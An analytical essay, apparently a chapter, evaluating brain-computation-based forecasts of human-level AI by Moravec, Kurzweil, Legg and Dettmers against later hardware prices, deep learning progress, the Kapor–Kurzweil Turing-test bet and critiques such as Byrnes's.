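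The 1976 forecast was much less accurate. It implied that a million dollars would buy a trillion operations per second by 1986. At Virginia Tech's price, a million dollars bought about 2 trillion in 2003, so the forecast was probably more than 15 years too early. In 1976 Moravec expected a sudden acceleration, while in 1988 he extended a long historical trend, which ran slightly faster than he expected.

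### Did he predict AI for 2010 or 2028?

The capability forecast is harder to score because people disagree about what it was. Yudkowsky's essay includes an imaginary conversation in which Moravec, in 1988, predicts strong AI in "2010 or thereabouts". Yudkowsky wrote those words himself, as part of a wider argument that nobody can use the brain's computing power to predict when AI will arrive.

Several people objected in the comments. Christiano called this uncharitable and thought Moravec had expected transformative effects somewhere between 2010 and 2030, with broad error bars. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, relayed a citation of page 68 of *Mind Children*, "Human equivalence in 40 years", which would mean 2028. He then skimmed the book and found that the forty-year prediction was about the computing power of personal computers. Two pages later, Moravec describes the robot that people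 will work with in half a century, around 2038. Its reasoning "should be astonishingly better than a human's", and its perception and movement about as good as ours.

Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, quotes page 60, where Moravec says that a thousandfold error in his estimate would shift "the predicted arrival time of fully intelligent machines" by only 20 years. That remark makes sense only if intelligent machines arrive roughly when the hardware does, so Yudkowsky is right that Moravec used his hardware forecast to date the arrival of intelligent machines.

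Moravec based his forecast date for humanlike performance on personal computers, not supercomputers. According to his 2004 account, by the mid-1980s he thought it unlikely that anyone would give AI researchers a supercomputer. In the preface to his next book, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (Moravec, 1998), he wrote that *Mind Children* had "rescheduled" humanlike performance for personal computers in forty years. (He gave their price as $10,000, though the passage that Christiano quotes says $1,000.) Yudkowsky suggested that Moravec might have revised his view by 1998, after ten years had passed. However, the preface describes what the 1988 book said and agrees with page 68 of that book, so 2028 is the fair reading of his forecast.

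On that reading, the forecast date had not yet arrived by December 2026, and the forecast looked surprisingly good. Shane Legg's 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 fits a date that Moravec had published nearly forty years earlier. If the forecast proves right, Moravec will deserve only part of the credit. The cheap hardware arrived about ten years earlier than he expected, so his rule, applied to the actual arrival date, would have put human-level machines at around 2020. His published date can be right only because his error about what else AI needed cancels his error about hardware.

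### The date moves to 2040

Moravec himself moved away from 2028. *Superhumanism* (Platt, 1995), a profile of him, already reports 2040 as his date for robots with human-level intelligence. The publisher's description of his book *Robot* (Moravec, 1999) gives the same year, and has machines surpassing people by 2050.

| Written | Operations per second needed | When the hardware would be affordable | Human-level machines |
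|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | About 10^12 | $1 million by 1986 | About 1986 |
| 1988 | 10^13 | $10 million before 2010, $1,000 by 2030 | About 2028 |
| 1999 | 10^14 | $1,000 by about 2030 | 2040 |

Moravec's forecasts were inconsistent even within a single year. In the 1998 commentary he wrote of working patiently "towards AI around 2020", but in the paper itself he expected machines to reach the last human strongholds within half a century. *Rise of the Robots* (Moravec), an article for Scientific American, predicts that robots will only start to rival human intelligence by 2050.

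Moravec thought that faster growth in computing had largely made up for the higher requirement. His date was a decade later because he expected robots to develop through four generations, about ten years apart, with the abilities of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and finally a human. He expected the first generation by 2010. Reasoning would come last, as it had in evolution, and sales of commercial robots would fund each step.

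Moravec was right about robot vacuum cleaners, which he expected by 2005, but the general-purpose robots he forecast for 2010 didn't appear. AI instead learned from text and images, without first learning to control a body. By late 2026 it was helping to prove famous theorems, a job that his plan left to the fourth generation of robots. His 1998 paper contains a better guide to the order of events. In it, he pictured human abilities as a landscape slowly flooded by rising water, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Machines did become good at theorem proving before hand-eye coordination, but they learned to hold a conversation sooner than the picture suggests.

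### Did AI wait for cheap hardware?

Moravec's forecasts all rest on the claim that the computing power available to researchers sets the pace of AI. In his history of the field, researchers used machines costing about $10 million in the 1960s, $1 million in the 1970s and $10,000 by the late 1980s. Computing became cheaper about as quickly as their budgets per machine shrank, so a typical AI program had about 1 MIPS in both 1960 and 1990, while computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful. Once budgets per machine stopped falling, the power available to AI programs doubled every year, and computers began to read print, recognise speech and steer vans along highways.

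In the 1998 commentary, the economist Robin Hanson doubted this argument. He asked why, if computing power per researcher sets the pace, it wouldn't make sense to fire most of the researchers and give the rest supercomputers. He also noted that Moravec's successes, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they looked limited by computing power. Those researchers had chosen problems that seemed limited by knowledge, where faster machines might not help.

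Moravec replied with a toy model. A thousand researchers start with 100-MIPS workstations, and computing power per dollar doubles every year, so each researcher has 10^8 MIPS in year 20. If all but ten were fired and the savings spent on supercomputers, the remaining ten would each have that power by year 14. But Moravec didn't believe that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time. This was a large concession, because it meant that the date depends on the number of researchers and their luck as well as on hardware. Hanson pointed out that the model still didn't include how researchers and hardware trade off.

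The rise of deep learning is the best test of Moravec's forecasts because it came after he had published them. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with AlexNet, a neural network they trained in about a week on two graphics cards made for video games. The main methods dated from the 1980s, but by 2012 a small university group could afford enough computing to make them work and could find over a million labelled pictures to train on. AlexNet closely fits Moravec's 1998 description of "seeds long ago alleged barren" that were suddenly sprouting.

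Later progress also followed increases in computing, but it needed new methods to use them. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, asked in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay whether the chatbots of the 1960s could compete with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, if given enough computing. They plainly could not. Christiano's chess comparison also supports this view. Faster hardware contributed more than better software to reaching the standard of 1995, but the old programs had no realistic chance of reaching the standard of 2015, because extra computing had almost stopped improving them. McCarthy was right that ideas were missing in 1976, but people found many of them only after they had the machines to try them on, as Moravec had expected.

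Moravec was wrong that AI would have to wait for machines costing about $1,000. In 1998 he saw no reason to tie up a $20 million supercomputer to produce one artificial human when millions of real ones were available. When the commentator David Villa suggested spending the money anyway, Moravec answered that it would take at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and that too few people thought it would pay off. Within 25 years, companies were spending that much and more, because they had to pay for training. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which would occupy a machine running at Moravec's 10^14 operations per second for about a century.

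In the same 1998 paper, Moravec predicted that big computers "at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one inside a robot, would do the learning, and that manufacturers would then copy the results into huge numbers of cheaper machines. Using a supercomputer this way made commercial sense because a company could spread the cost over every copy it sold, and didn't have to compare it with the wages of one person.

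## Kurzweil's and Legg's forecasts of human-level AI in the late 2020s

Ray Kurzweil made the best-known forecast of human-level AI. He used the same method as Moravec, but counted connections between neurons instead of scaling up from the retina. He also allowed several more years for the software. He arrived at 2029 and has kept that forecast since 1999.

### Counting the brain's connections

Kurzweil (1999), in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, multiplied three round numbers:

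10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections per neuron × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

Kurzweil called this "conservatively high" and noted that other estimates were 10 to 1,000 times lower. His figure of 200 is far above realistic firing rates, but he also used the lowest plausible number of connections. His total is only about 20 times Carlsmith's central figure.

Kurzweil's next book on the subject, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), gives two estimates of the computing power needed to simulate the brain. Its appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), gives about 10^16 calculations per second for a functional simulation, which reproduces what each region of the brain does. Simulating the important details of every neuron and connection would need about 10^19. He used the lower figure for his predicted dates.

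In 1999 he expected the hardware by 2020. Two years earlier, $2,000 worth of neural-network chips could do about 2 billion connection calculations per second, and he assumed that this would double every year:

(2 × 10^9) × 2^23 ≈ 1.7 × 10^16

An ordinary $1,000 computer would take until 2025, because general-purpose calculations cost more. Kurzweil preferred the earlier date because he thought most computing would use neural networks by then. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) moved the date to 2023, and the 2005 appendix gives the same year. But in *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (Scientific American, 2008), he went back to "around 2020".

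### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2000. The trend continued through five technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over. He estimated that computing would not approach the physical limits of matter and energy until after 2100.

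He explained the pattern with what he called the law of accelerating returns, the idea that each generation of a technology helps people to build the next. In the mathematical version, V is the computing power that a dollar buys and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

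These two equations give ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then added the total resources that people devote to computing, N, which also grow exponentially. Knowledge now grows at the rate c₂NV, and the result is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. The curve he fitted to the data was

log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

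For 2000 this gives 2.5 × 10^9, and for 2023 it gives 10^16.

The assumption that more computing power always brings proportionally more knowledge is weak. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, growth can slow down even while spending rises. The curve fits twentieth-century data well, but that isn't much evidence either way, because Kurzweil chose its constants to fit those data.

### What $1,000 bought in the 2020s

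One of Kurzweil's early forecasts held up. In 1999 he predicted that a $1,000 computer would do about a trillion calculations per second in 2009. AMD sold a $379 graphics card in 2009 that could do 2.7 trillion, though ordinary processors were still well short of one trillion.

For the 2020s the answer depends heavily on numerical precision, the number of bits a chip uses for each number. Arithmetic with fewer bits is less accurate but much cheaper, and neural networks tolerate it well. Nvidia's $999 RTX 5080 card of 2025 has a different peak speed at each precision:

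| Precision | Operations per second | Shortfall from 10^16 | When Kurzweil's curve reached this speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 9 × 10^11 | 11,000 times | 2010 |
| 32-bit | 5.6 × 10^13 | 180 times | 2016 |
| 16-bit | 2.3 × 10^14 | 44 times | 2018 |
| 8-bit | 4.5 × 10^14 | 22 times | 2019 |
| 4-bit | 9 × 10^14 | 11 times | 2020 |

The bottom rows are the fairest to Kurzweil, who said that his figures from 2000 onwards assumed neural-network calculations that take little computing power. Adjusting for inflation also helps him, since $1,000 in 1999 was worth nearly $2,000 in 2025, enough for two cards. Even so, the hardware fell short of his forecast by a factor of about five, two years after the date in his 2005 appendix. At 32 bits it fell short by a factor of about 90.

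Kurzweil's own later figures show the same slowdown, with computing per dollar still growing exponentially but not accelerating as he had forecast. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, after inflation, and that this was doubling about every 16 months. On his forecast curve, the gain between 2005 and 2023 would have been about 220,000 times, and the doubling time would have fallen to 11 months. In a talk transcribed by Coconote, he showed a price chart ending at 65 billion calculations per second per dollar. That is 6.5 × 10^13 for $1,000, or about 1/150 of what he had forecast for 2023.

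Buyers with more money could get this much computing power sooner. Kurzweil expected a supercomputer to reach 2 × 10^16 operations per second around 2010, and the fastest one passed that speed by 2013. According to his latest book, a Google Cloud system could do 2.6 × 10^19 operations per second by 2023, more than his estimate for a detailed simulation of the brain.

### How he got to 2029 and 2045

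Kurzweil wrote that hardware matching the brain's capacity was "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level AI, and that the software mattered even more. In the 1999 book, he allowed roughly nine years for software, between the hardware date of 2020 and human-level AI in 2029. He later moved the hardware date to 2023 but kept 2029, which cut the allowance to six years.

His main plan for the software was to copy the brain. Researchers would slice and scan a frozen brain, or send blood-cell-sized robots through the capillaries of a living one, and then work out what each region does. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his argument that this would be ready in time because brain-scan resolution and the amount of data were both doubling every year, and working models followed soon after the data. AI Impacts objects that he never put software progress on the same scale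 as hardware, or measured it in years, so it is unclear why it should take until 2029 and not 2049. In the 2001 essay, he also expected the tiny robots, which he considered the most practical way to capture the brain's detail, by 2030, which fits awkwardly with a 2029 forecast.

In remarks collected on a page of updates titled *Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil says that in 1999 he used his price data to predict human-level intelligence by 2029. He got 2020 from the data and added nine years based on his judgment about neuroscience.

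The date for the singularity, 2045, depends on hardware in a different way. Kurzweil uses the word for a period of change so fast that people can't follow it without enhancing their own minds. He multiplied 10^16 calculations per second by 10 billion people to get 10^26 for the whole human race. By the early 2030s, he estimated, the world would be spending $1 trillion a year on computers, and $1,000 would buy 10^17 calculations per second. Each year's new machines would then match all human brains combined:

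(10^12 / 10^3) × 10^17 = 10^26

Kurzweil placed the singularity later, in the mid-2040s, because he thought this change would not be profound enough. He expected that by then $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second, so a year's new machines would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

AI Impacts asks why a billion is the right multiple, and why matching the whole human race wouldn't already be disruptive. The book is also inconsistent about the year, since its appendix has $1,000 buying 10^26 calculations per second around 2049. *The Prophet*, a review in The New Republic, calls Kurzweil's singularity "somewhat hard to pin down by design". It's hard to see what could happen in 2045 that would clearly prove him right or wrong.

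### Text instead of brain scans

The plan to copy the brain has not succeeded so far. Kurzweil wrote in 2008 that complete maps of the brain's relevant features would be possible by the third decade of the century, and a list of his milestones in Computerwoche includes computers simulating an entire human brain by 2025. Neuroscientists published the first full wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain in 2024. The fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, and a human brain has 600,000 times as many.

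The models that came closest to human-level AI learned mainly from text. Kurzweil's 2024 book describes deep learning as recreating the powers of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. Deep learning's artificial neurons derive from simplified models of real ones developed in the 1940s and 1950s, long before the brain scans he was counting on. Engineers found the rest largely by trying out designs on computers and keeping what worked.

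Kurzweil deserves some credit for his second choice, training large neural networks to read, which the 2001 essay also describes. He expected computers to understand what they read by the second decade of the century, after which "we can then have our computers read all of the world's literature". That is a good description of how GPT-3 and its successors learned, and the timing was close. However, he gave the idea only a paragraph and called reverse engineering the brain "the most compelling scenario". He did not estimate what such training would cost, and like Moravec he tied his dates to the computing power that $1,000 would buy.

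### Legg's forecast

Shane Legg's forecast came within a year of Kurzweil's. According to AIgazine, Legg published a probability curve in 2009 for the arrival of AGI, with the most likely time in the mid-2020s and an average close to 2028. The probability that AGI would have arrived rose from near zero in the early 2010s to more than 50% by the late 2020s. A curve is a better way to state a forecast than a single year because it shows how likely Legg thought an early or late arrival was.

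The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) groups Legg with Moravec and Kurzweil as forecasters who started from the brain's operations per second. But when Legg explained his belief in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he emphasized the growth of computing power and data. Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which Legg read around 2001, had convinced him that both would grow exponentially for decades. Legg inferred that learning algorithms able to use ever more of both would become very valuable, so people would find them. His argument doesn't require a brain scan, and it describes what happened in the 2010s better than Kurzweil's main plan does.

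Legg later distinguished minimal AGI, which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, from full AGI, which covers the whole range of human thought, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he gave a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years later. His November 2026 estimate of 65% makes his old date look good for minimal AGI. If he is right about the gap, full AGI would come in the early 2030s, somewhat later than the 2009 average.

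### The bet with Mitch Kapor

Kurzweil's 2029 forecast is unusual in being the subject of a formally judged bet. In *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor wagered that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, judges hold typed conversations with a computer and with people, and try to tell which is which. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet. The $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

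The two men agreed on a demanding version of the Turing test, which Kurzweil (2002) sets out in *A wager on the Turing test*. Three judges each spend two hours interviewing each of four candidates, one computer and three people. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges must rank it as at least as human as two of the people.

Kapor argued that people learn mainly from experience and that book learning only builds on it. A machine that had merely read a great deal would therefore fail to pass as human. Language models have been a hard test of that argument. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that after five-minute conversations with both OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to play a character, and an actual human, people picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time.

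Five minutes of conversation is a much weaker test than two hours with a determined judge. Kurzweil had rejected an earlier claim that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of dubious claims before a machine really passed. By December 2026 nobody had won the bet. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave Kurzweil an 85% chance in September 2025. Two months earlier, traders on Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* had put it at 60%. Manifold's question resolves in Kurzweil's favour only if the foundation announces that he won, so it also depends on someone organising the test.

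The test may be a poor measure of human-level AI, so Kurzweil could lose the bet even if he is right about when such AI arrives. He points out in his 2024 book that a machine would have to hide its abilities to pass, because a candidate that solves any maths problem instantly is obviously not a person. He thinks that by the time a machine could pass, it would be far better than the best humans in most fields.

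That book reaffirms both 2029 and 2045. Kurzweil notes that a 2018 survey of AI experts had pointed to about 2060, and that forecasters on Metaculus had moved their estimates from the 2040s and 2050s to 2029 by May 2022. Their estimates later fell to as early as 2026, which put him "technically in the slow-timelines camp".

### Grading the other predictions

People often cite Kurzweil's success with other predictions as a reason to trust his 2029 forecast. Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil's predictions* repeats his claim to have been right on 86% of 147 predictions. That figure comes from his own 2010 review of what the 1999 book said about 2009. It includes 115 predictions he judged entirely correct and 12 he judged "essentially correct", meaning that they came true within a year or two.

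Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to grade the same book. They judged about half of its predictions for 2009 right and half wrong, which is good for guesses made ten years ahead but well below 86%. For *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), Armstrong divided the next chapter into 105 statements and had 34 volunteers rate each one on a scale from true to false. They rated more than half plainly false.

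Some of the failures are obvious in the book's summary of 2019, where people use computers mainly through displays in their glasses and contact lenses, and talk and gesture to them instead of typing. The prediction that people would be starting to have relationships with automated personalities was early but no longer looks silly. Marking is partly subjective, and volunteers from an internet forum are not a random sample. Still, Armstrong's method is much better than Kurzweil's, because the markers had no stake in the result and several people judged each statement.

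### Right for the wrong reason?

If human-level AI arrives around 2029, would that show that forecasting from the brain's computing power worked? The AI Futures Project thinks the method has had "a surprisingly good track record", at least compared with what most people at the time would probably have said. This view has some merit. Around 2000, a forecast of human-level AI within 30 years was well outside the mainstream, and Kurzweil and Legg made it publicly and stuck to it. They expected computing to keep growing exponentially for decades and AI to improve with it, and both happened.

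The forecasts deserve much less credit for the exact year. The same method gave Moravec dates of 1986, 2028 and 2040. With that many dates spread over half a century, one or two were likely to be close to the right one, and those are the ones people remember. Legg's forecast is not a second, independent success, because he got the main idea from Kurzweil's book.

Kurzweil's reasoning can be repeated with actual hardware prices. At one doubling in performance per dollar every 16 months, a $1,000 graphics card reaches 10^16 operations per second around 2030, even at 4-bit precision. Adding the six to nine years he allowed for software gives the second half of the 2030s. If human-level AI arrives in 2029 instead, it will be because he made two mistakes that cancel out: he expected cheap hardware too early, and he assumed the software would have to come after it.

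Legg's reasoning holds up better than Kurzweil's. He expected learning methods that improve with more computing and data, and his forecast didn't depend on a particular price or on a map of the brain. But his argument doesn't single out 2028 either. It would have fitted 2020 or 2040 about as well, because it doesn't specify how much computing and data such methods need.

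## Dettmers's arguments that hardware cannot reach human-level AI

Tim Dettmers also started from an estimate of the brain's computing power, but his was more than 50,000 times the one in Kurzweil's 1999 book. He concluded that machines were unlikely to match that power this century, and later that they never would. He knows the hardware well. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents*, Dettmers (2026) describes his earlier work on quantization, which means storing a neural network's numbers in fewer bits so that it needs less memory. One of his methods, QLoRA, became a standard tool in the industry.

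### A network inside every neuron

In his 2015 essay *The Brain vs Deep Learning*, Dettmers objected that Kurzweil had counted only neurons, their connections and how often they fire. Newer experiments had shown that dendrites, the branching fibres through which a neuron receives signals, do some processing themselves. A dendrite can produce a local spike that strengthens the signals on neighbouring branches, and this may or may not make the whole cell fire.

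To Dettmers this looked like a convolutional network, the kind of neural network then used to recognise images. Such a network passes small filters over an image to pick out patterns, then keeps the strongest response in each area. In his comparison, the synapses are the network's adjustable weights, the branches of the dendrites do the filtering, and a dendritic spike picks out the strongest response. A single neuron would then need about as much computing as a small network:

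8.6 × 10^10 × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (5 × 50 × 5) = 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s

The first two numbers are the brain's neuron count and the updates per second. Each neuron has 10,000 synapses, and the calculation includes the last five time steps for each synapse. The last bracket covers five branches on each of 50 dendrites, again over five time steps. Dettmers called the total a lower bound because it leaves out learning and everything that proteins and genes do inside the cell.

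Later research supports the comparison itself. *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons* found that a network needed five to eight layers, usually with about 1,000 artificial neurons, to predict the output of one simulated cortical neuron with 99% accuracy.

Some of Dettmers's inputs are inconsistent with each other. He says that 50 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are tiny cells in the cerebellum with about four dendrites and 15 inputs each, yet his formula uses 50 dendrites and 10,000 synapses for every neuron. He also chose five time steps by imagining the brain as a video at 30 frames per second, where five steps last a sixth of a second, but at 200 updates per second they last only a fortieth of a second. Correcting both problems would lower the total by roughly a factor of 16, which is small compared with the problem that Steven Byrnes later found.

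### Twenty-one doublings

To estimate when supercomputers would reach his figure, Dettmers needed their speed in practice. He used HPCG, a newer benchmark than the standard TOP500 test, because it requires much more communication between processors. The top-ranked machine on HPCG, China's Tianhe-2, ran at 0.58 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so supercomputers would have to double in speed about 21 times to reach his figure.

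| Doubling time | Basis | Brain-level supercomputer |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 year | What he called Moore's law | 2037 |
| 1.8 years | Average of the previous 60 years | 2053 |
| 3 years | Growth of network bandwidth | 2078 |

Moore's law usually means a doubling about every two years, which would have given a date of 2057, so his earliest date was more optimistic than its label suggests. He preferred the latest date and thought that even a date after 2100 might be close to right. Transistors would be a few atoms wide by about 2025, chip factories already cost $9 billion each, and the supercomputer Tianhe-2 used 24 megawatts.

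Dettmers was about right on his chosen benchmark. The American supercomputer El Capitan reached 17.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 2025, according to TOP500. That is 30 times Tianhe-2's speed, or about five doublings in ten years.

Computing power for AI training grew faster than Dettmers had projected. In 2025 Meta announced, in a passage that Nesov quotes, that it was training its Llama 4 Behemoth model on 32,000 GPUs (graphics chips), each sustaining 390 trillion operations per second. Together they performed about 1.2 × 10^19 operations per second, more than 14 doublings above Tianhe-2. This comparison overstates the growth, because Meta's chips used 8-bit numbers and the benchmark uses 64-bit ones. But Dettmers had expected deep learning to do *worse* than the benchmark, because it moves so much data between machines, and even his fastest projection allowed for only about ten doublings in that time.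 Companies bought far more chips than he had allowed for, and engineers designed those chips for the arithmetic used in AI training.

### Multiplying where one should add

In *Comments on The Singularity Is Nowhere Near* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes noted that multiplying the formula's two brackets gives 62.5 million operations per neuron at every update, one for every combination of a synapse, one of its five recent states, a branch and one of that branch's five recent states. In most of these combinations, the synapse and the branch are unrelated, because the synapse is on a different branch, and usually on a different dendrite.

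Byrnes argued that a sensible program would process each synapse once, add up the results on each branch and pass the totals to the cell. The numbers of synapses and branches should therefore be added. The program also doesn't need to go back over old time steps, because it can keep a running state and update it. At any given moment, most synapses have been quiet for hundreds of milliseconds, so the program can skip them, which reduces the computation by roughly another factor of ten.

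| | Dettmers | With Byrnes's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 8.6 × 10^10 | 8.6 × 10^10 |
| Updates per second | 200 | 200 |
| Synapses and branches | 10,000 × 250 | 10,000 + 250 |
| Looking back in time | × 25 | × 1 |
| Skipping quiet synapses | × 1 | × 1/10 |
| Total FLOP/s | 1.075 × 10^21 | About 2 × 10^16 |

Byrnes estimated the overall reduction at a factor of about 50,000. He asked readers not to treat the resulting figure as his own estimate of the brain's computing power, and deferred to Carlsmith, whose range includes it. The figure is also almost identical to Kurzweil's 1999 estimate, which is the kind Dettmers had set out to replace.

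The objection is convincing because it hardly depends on neuroscience. Even if everything Dettmers wrote about dendrites is correct, the formula counts operations that no program would need to perform.

### Why a simulation doesn't set a minimum

Even a correct count would have shown only how much computing is enough. To establish a minimum, Dettmers would also have had to show that no other program could do the same job with less.

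Copying a mechanism can take vastly more computation than reproducing its function. Byrnes gives the example of brain circuits that produce a regular rhythm, which have baffled neuroscientists for generations, though a programmer can produce a rhythm with one line of code. A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that even convolution, the central operation in Dettmers's model, has a well-known shortcut, the fast Fourier transform. Another commenter thought the analysis would be much more reasonable as an estimate for whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular brain in software.

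According to the page on *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons*, imitating artificial neurons with models of biological ones might be just as wasteful as the reverse. If so, someone using Dettmers's method could "prove" that a simple artificial network is more powerful than the brain tissue needed to copy it.

Dettmers anticipated this objection. He called it "rather arrogant" to expect better algorithms than the brain's when nobody understood how the brain learns. He argued that evolution had worked on brains for hundreds of millions of years, and that they use so much energy that each species has about as many neurons as it can feed. He also called the hope of out-designing the brain "unfalsifiable" because no number of failures would disprove it, though a success would prove it.

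Dettmers was right that hoping for better algorithms isn't evidence that they will come. But he was arguing that something was unlikely to happen for the rest of the century, so he needed a positive reason to think better algorithms were unlikely. Evolution is a weak reason, because it selected for designs that cells can build and 20 watts can run. A design that meets those constraints very well can still work badly on a computer. Dettmers accepted part of this when he discussed aeroplanes, which fly without copying birds in detail. He thought the question was which details an engineer could leave out.

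Language models use far less computing than the 10^21 FLOP/s that Dettmers thinks human-level AI requires. For each token (a word or piece of a word), they perform roughly two operations per active parameter (an adjustable number the model uses for that token). A model that writes 100 tokens per second would need about 5 × 10^18 active parameters to use 10^21 FLOP/s. GPT-3 had 175 billion, about 30 million times fewer, and nobody has built a model with close to 5 × 10^18. The models of late 2026 still couldn't do everything people do, so they don't conclusively refute his requirement, but it's hard to see why the missing abilities should need millions of times more computing.

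### From "unlikely this century" to "never"

About five years after the essay, Dettmers wrote in an online comment that AGI would be "physically impossible with classical computers". He argued that engineers can't build parts smaller than atoms, a chip can shed only so much heat per unit of area, and signals can't travel faster than light. He expected hardware to reach these limits "within a couple of years", with room for about two more orders of magnitude of capability. He thought adding more chips wouldn't help for long, because they would spend more and more of their time communicating. He saw quantum computing, perhaps around 2035, as the only way to get past these limits.

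Dettmers defined AGI strictly, as a system that answers like a competent human and avoids "silly" mistakes. He was willing to accept a colleague's forecast if AGI only had to solve problems better than people on average.

It isn't clear how to measure two orders of magnitude of capability. If he meant training compute, growth soon used up that allowance. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimates that training compute grows about fourfold a year, which multiplies it by 100 in just over three years.

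### The cost of moving data

Dettmers returned to the subject on 10 December 2025 in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, this time concentrating on chips and giving no estimate for the brain. He argued that computing involves bringing information together from different places and then combining it. Smaller transistors make the combining more efficient, but they improve the movement of information much less.

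A processor's larger caches, the small memories built into it, use the same technology as its smallest ones but are slower because their contents are physically further away. Memory already takes up most of the area of a modern chip. Dettmers wrote that a manufacturer could easily make a chip that performs 10^19 operations per second, but that memory couldn't supply it with data fast enough, so most of that speed would be useless.

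Companies that run chatbots deal with this problem every day. According to *Dwarkesh Reiner Pope LLM Training and Serving*, a set of notes on an interview, a typical GPU can do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to fetch one 4-bit number from memory. If a chatbot answered one user at a time, it would use each number only once per token, and the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time. Companies therefore answer hundreds of users together and use each number for all of them. A DeepSeek model that activates 32 of its 256 specialised sub-networks at a time needs about 2,400 conversations at once, and in practice two or three times as many.

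This part of the essay holds up well, but the evidence is more mixed on whether the problem is getting worse. The same notes describe the ratio of 300 as roughly stable over three generations of Nvidia chips, because memory bandwidth grew along with arithmetic speed. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* likewise put bandwidth growth at two to three times per generation, but found no improvement in latency, the delay before data starts to arrive. Higher bandwidth can therefore keep a chip busy serving many users, but it helps much less when a single user wants an answer as quickly as possible.

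### Did GPUs stop improving in 2018?

Dettmers's December essay claims that GPUs "maxed out in performance per cost around 2018". He attributed later gains to features that manufacturers can add only once, such as special circuits for multiplying matrices, faster memory, and arithmetic with 16, then 8, then 4 bits. He thought these were now exhausted, except for improvements to memory and packaging. His own research had identified the best number formats, and hardware makers had adopted them.

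Comparing gaming cards on 32-bit operations excludes gains from lower precision. Nvidia's RTX 2080 cost $699 in 2018 and could do about 10 trillion 32-bit operations per second. The $999 RTX 5080 of 2025 can do 56 trillion, nearly four times as many per dollar, so the claim is wrong if taken literally. But operations per dollar doubled only every three years or so, and memory bandwidth per dollar rose by only about half. Someone who cares mainly about moving data could reasonably see little progress.

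The day after the essay appeared, Nvidia advertised that its Blackwell chips train models three times as fast as the previous generation, with nearly twice the performance per dollar. Part of the gain may come from 4-bit arithmetic, the last feature on Dettmers's list. Blackwell was the first Nvidia design with built-in support for it, as Nvidia explains in a post on training with 4-bit numbers.

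Dettmers has a good point about precision. Going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings, and two more would leave one bit. His general argument is weaker, because a series of one-off improvements is still a trend if engineers keep finding new ones, as they did throughout the period covered by Kurzweil's chart of computing prices. Cannell took up the separate question of how much less energy each operation could use.

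### The unused 80%

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at the AI cloud company Together AI, replied within a week. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that AI was nowhere near the limits of even existing chips. Leading training runs often used only about 20% of their chips' theoretical computing capacity, and running finished models for users often used less than 10%.

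Meta's numbers for Behemoth are consistent with this. Nvidia rates its H100 chip at just under 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. If Meta used that chip, 390 trillion is about 20% of its rated speed. Doubling that share would add as much computing power as doubling the number of chips.

But low utilisation also supports Dettmers, because waiting for data is one of the main reasons that chips sit idle. Better software can clearly remove some of this waiting, and the disagreement is about how much. SemiAnalysis describe how, at very high speeds, much of the delay comes from starting and coordinating many small programs on the chip, which a tool called TileRT avoids by combining them into one. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, argues in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that designing models, software and chips together can turn a series of twofold gains into a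 hundredfold one. That is possible, but using the full arithmetic capacity of existing chips would give only a fivefold gain in training. The rest would have to come from different models and new chips.

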